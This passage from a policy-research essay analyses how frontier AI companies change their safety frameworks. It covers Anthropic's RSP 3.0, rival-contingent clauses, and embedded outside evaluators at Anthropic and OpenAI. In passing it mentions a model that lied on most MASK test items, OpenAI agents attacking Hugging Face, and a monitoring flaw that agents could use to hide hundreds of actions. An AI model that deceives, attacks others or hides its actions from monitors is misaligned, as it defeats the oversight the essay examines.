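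Many revisions strengthen some commitments and weaken others, so the coder should record a direction of change for each commitment rather than for the whole document. A commitment can also disappear because the company has met it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that a goal on internal red-teaming, due in January 2027, was removed from the published list on 19 October 2026 because the company had completed it. A program that compared the lists before and after that date would show only that the goal had been deleted.

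A company can also break a commitment without changing its text. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and criticises them, but the scores are specific enough to check.

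### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The steps it will take regardless include the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. Its recommendations include security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously committed to provide itself once its models reached a higher level of capability.

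The new policy also reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause, but it did not promise to do so.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. The matching promise is unusually helpful to researchers because the company has said in advance what would make it follow a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments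 related to competitors.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). If he is right, a pause pledge becomes harder to keep as a company's models approach the threshold, whatever its rivals do. A study of weakened commitments would therefore have to control for how close each company is to the threshold. Otherwise, companies that run into the same difficulty at about the same time would appear to be copying each other.

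Version 3.0 was not the first framework to make safeguards depend on rivals. Each of the three leading developers had already written a clause about what others do:

| Date | Version | When the company may do less |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a catastrophe |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
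| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rivals don't adopt the stronger safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead |

OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

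By the dates alone, Anthropic led here too, since Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's looser clause after 112 days and OpenAI after 182. But Google DeepMind also described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and Anthropic did the same 385 days later. Anthropic may have followed Google DeepMind on that point, or all three companies may have been responding to the same commercial pressure.

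### Testing the excuse

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Gallagher predicted that the rest of the industry would follow. A researcher testing this has to define the event in advance, and a reasonable definition is that a company deletes or loosens its conditions for halting development without also publishing more about its risks. By METR's count, seven companies besides Anthropic had such conditions in December 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. If these companies used Anthropic's change as an excuse, their hazard of weakening should be higher after 24 February 2026 than before, and highest among those that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

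The earlier period matters because companies were already straining their rules. Gallagher's other main examples are OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think. OpenAI's framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. Google relied on evaluations of an older model for its update. Both releases came in the first half of February 2026, before version 3.0, so Anthropic's change can't have prompted them. A count that began in March wouldn't show that the rate was already high.

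Since then, no rival is known to have deleted its halting conditions and cited Anthropic. Most of the known changes have instead been towards the fuller frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. That is only weak evidence against the prediction, because legal duties can explain those documents and a company can write one document for the law while loosening another. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this, with a thin compliance framework beside its detailed voluntary policy. Nobody appears to have compared all seven voluntary texts before and after February.

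Suppose someone found that none of the seven companies had weakened its halting conditions by late November 2026. If each company had a 5% chance of doing so in any half-year without Anthropic's influence, the chance that none would in those nine months is 58%. If Anthropic's example tripled each company's chance to 15%, the chance that none would is 18%. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should then put the chance of influence on that scale at 24%. With only seven companies and nine months of data, the finding would make such influence less likely but couldn't rule it out.

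### A rival's promise on the same day

Rivals can also match a commitment that strengthens safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) dates his response to the same day.

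In the earlier example of three firms, a follower within three months could give a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5 in favour of influence. A reply on the same day is much stronger evidence. Suppose that Altman would have made this pledge within a month anyway, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July and the public was alarmed. The chance that he would have made it on the same day as Amodei is then about one in thirty. If he would have replied on the same day half the time when following Amodei, the likelihood ratio is 15.

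The stated reason names the actor being followed, which no gap between dates can do. Without it, the two pledges might be separate responses to the Hugging Face attack, and how strongly the gap favored influence over that explanation would depend on how close together one expects a shock to put two announcements. The statement is also more credible than Anthropic's claim to have influenced rivals in 2023, because a company gains little by presenting itself as second. It doesn't rule out private talks before the essay appeared or show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept outsiders away.

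OpenAI had already let in some outside researchers. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several flaws in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. So the pledge probably changed how much access OpenAI promised more than whether it would let outsiders in at all.

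Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes rivals' matching of Anthropic to what its recruits tell them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Researchers could test this account of competition for staff with dated records of rejected job offers. It can't explain Altman's reply, which came within a few hours, too soon for a recruit to have carried the message. A wish not to look less responsible than a rival explains that reply better.

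### Whether the promise became practice

Anthropic moved first from promise to practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Who adopted first depends, again, on the rule:

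| What counts as adoption | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge | 12 September | 12 September |
| Any outside team working inside, including a short pilot | 15 October | 21 July |
| A programme announced after the pledge | 15 October | 16 November |
| Employee-like access | 15 October | Not by 28 November |

The second row is the least certain, because METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year and may have had some inside access for that work.

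The last row depends on the terms of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish.

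OpenAI varies outside evaluators' access by task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators, but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

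OpenAI's terms have nevertheless moved towards Anthropic's. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic's example may have contributed to the change, but METR may have too, since it proposed terms for such work on 14 October and was dealing with both companies. A similar shared adviser complicates the account of 2023.

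The stated reason has changed too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that both companies signed later in September, and Mowshowitz points out that it doesn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but the sentence it quotes says only that the work "also" supports the Accord. ITPro also mentions a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI that week, but the company was already negotiating with outside reviewers in October, so the suit could at most have affected the date of the announcement.

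A researcher should therefore record the pledge and the practice as separate events and start a second clock on 12 September. For employee-like access, Anthropic's clock stops after 33 days. OpenAI's is censored at 77 days, on 28 November, when Mowshowitz published his assessment.
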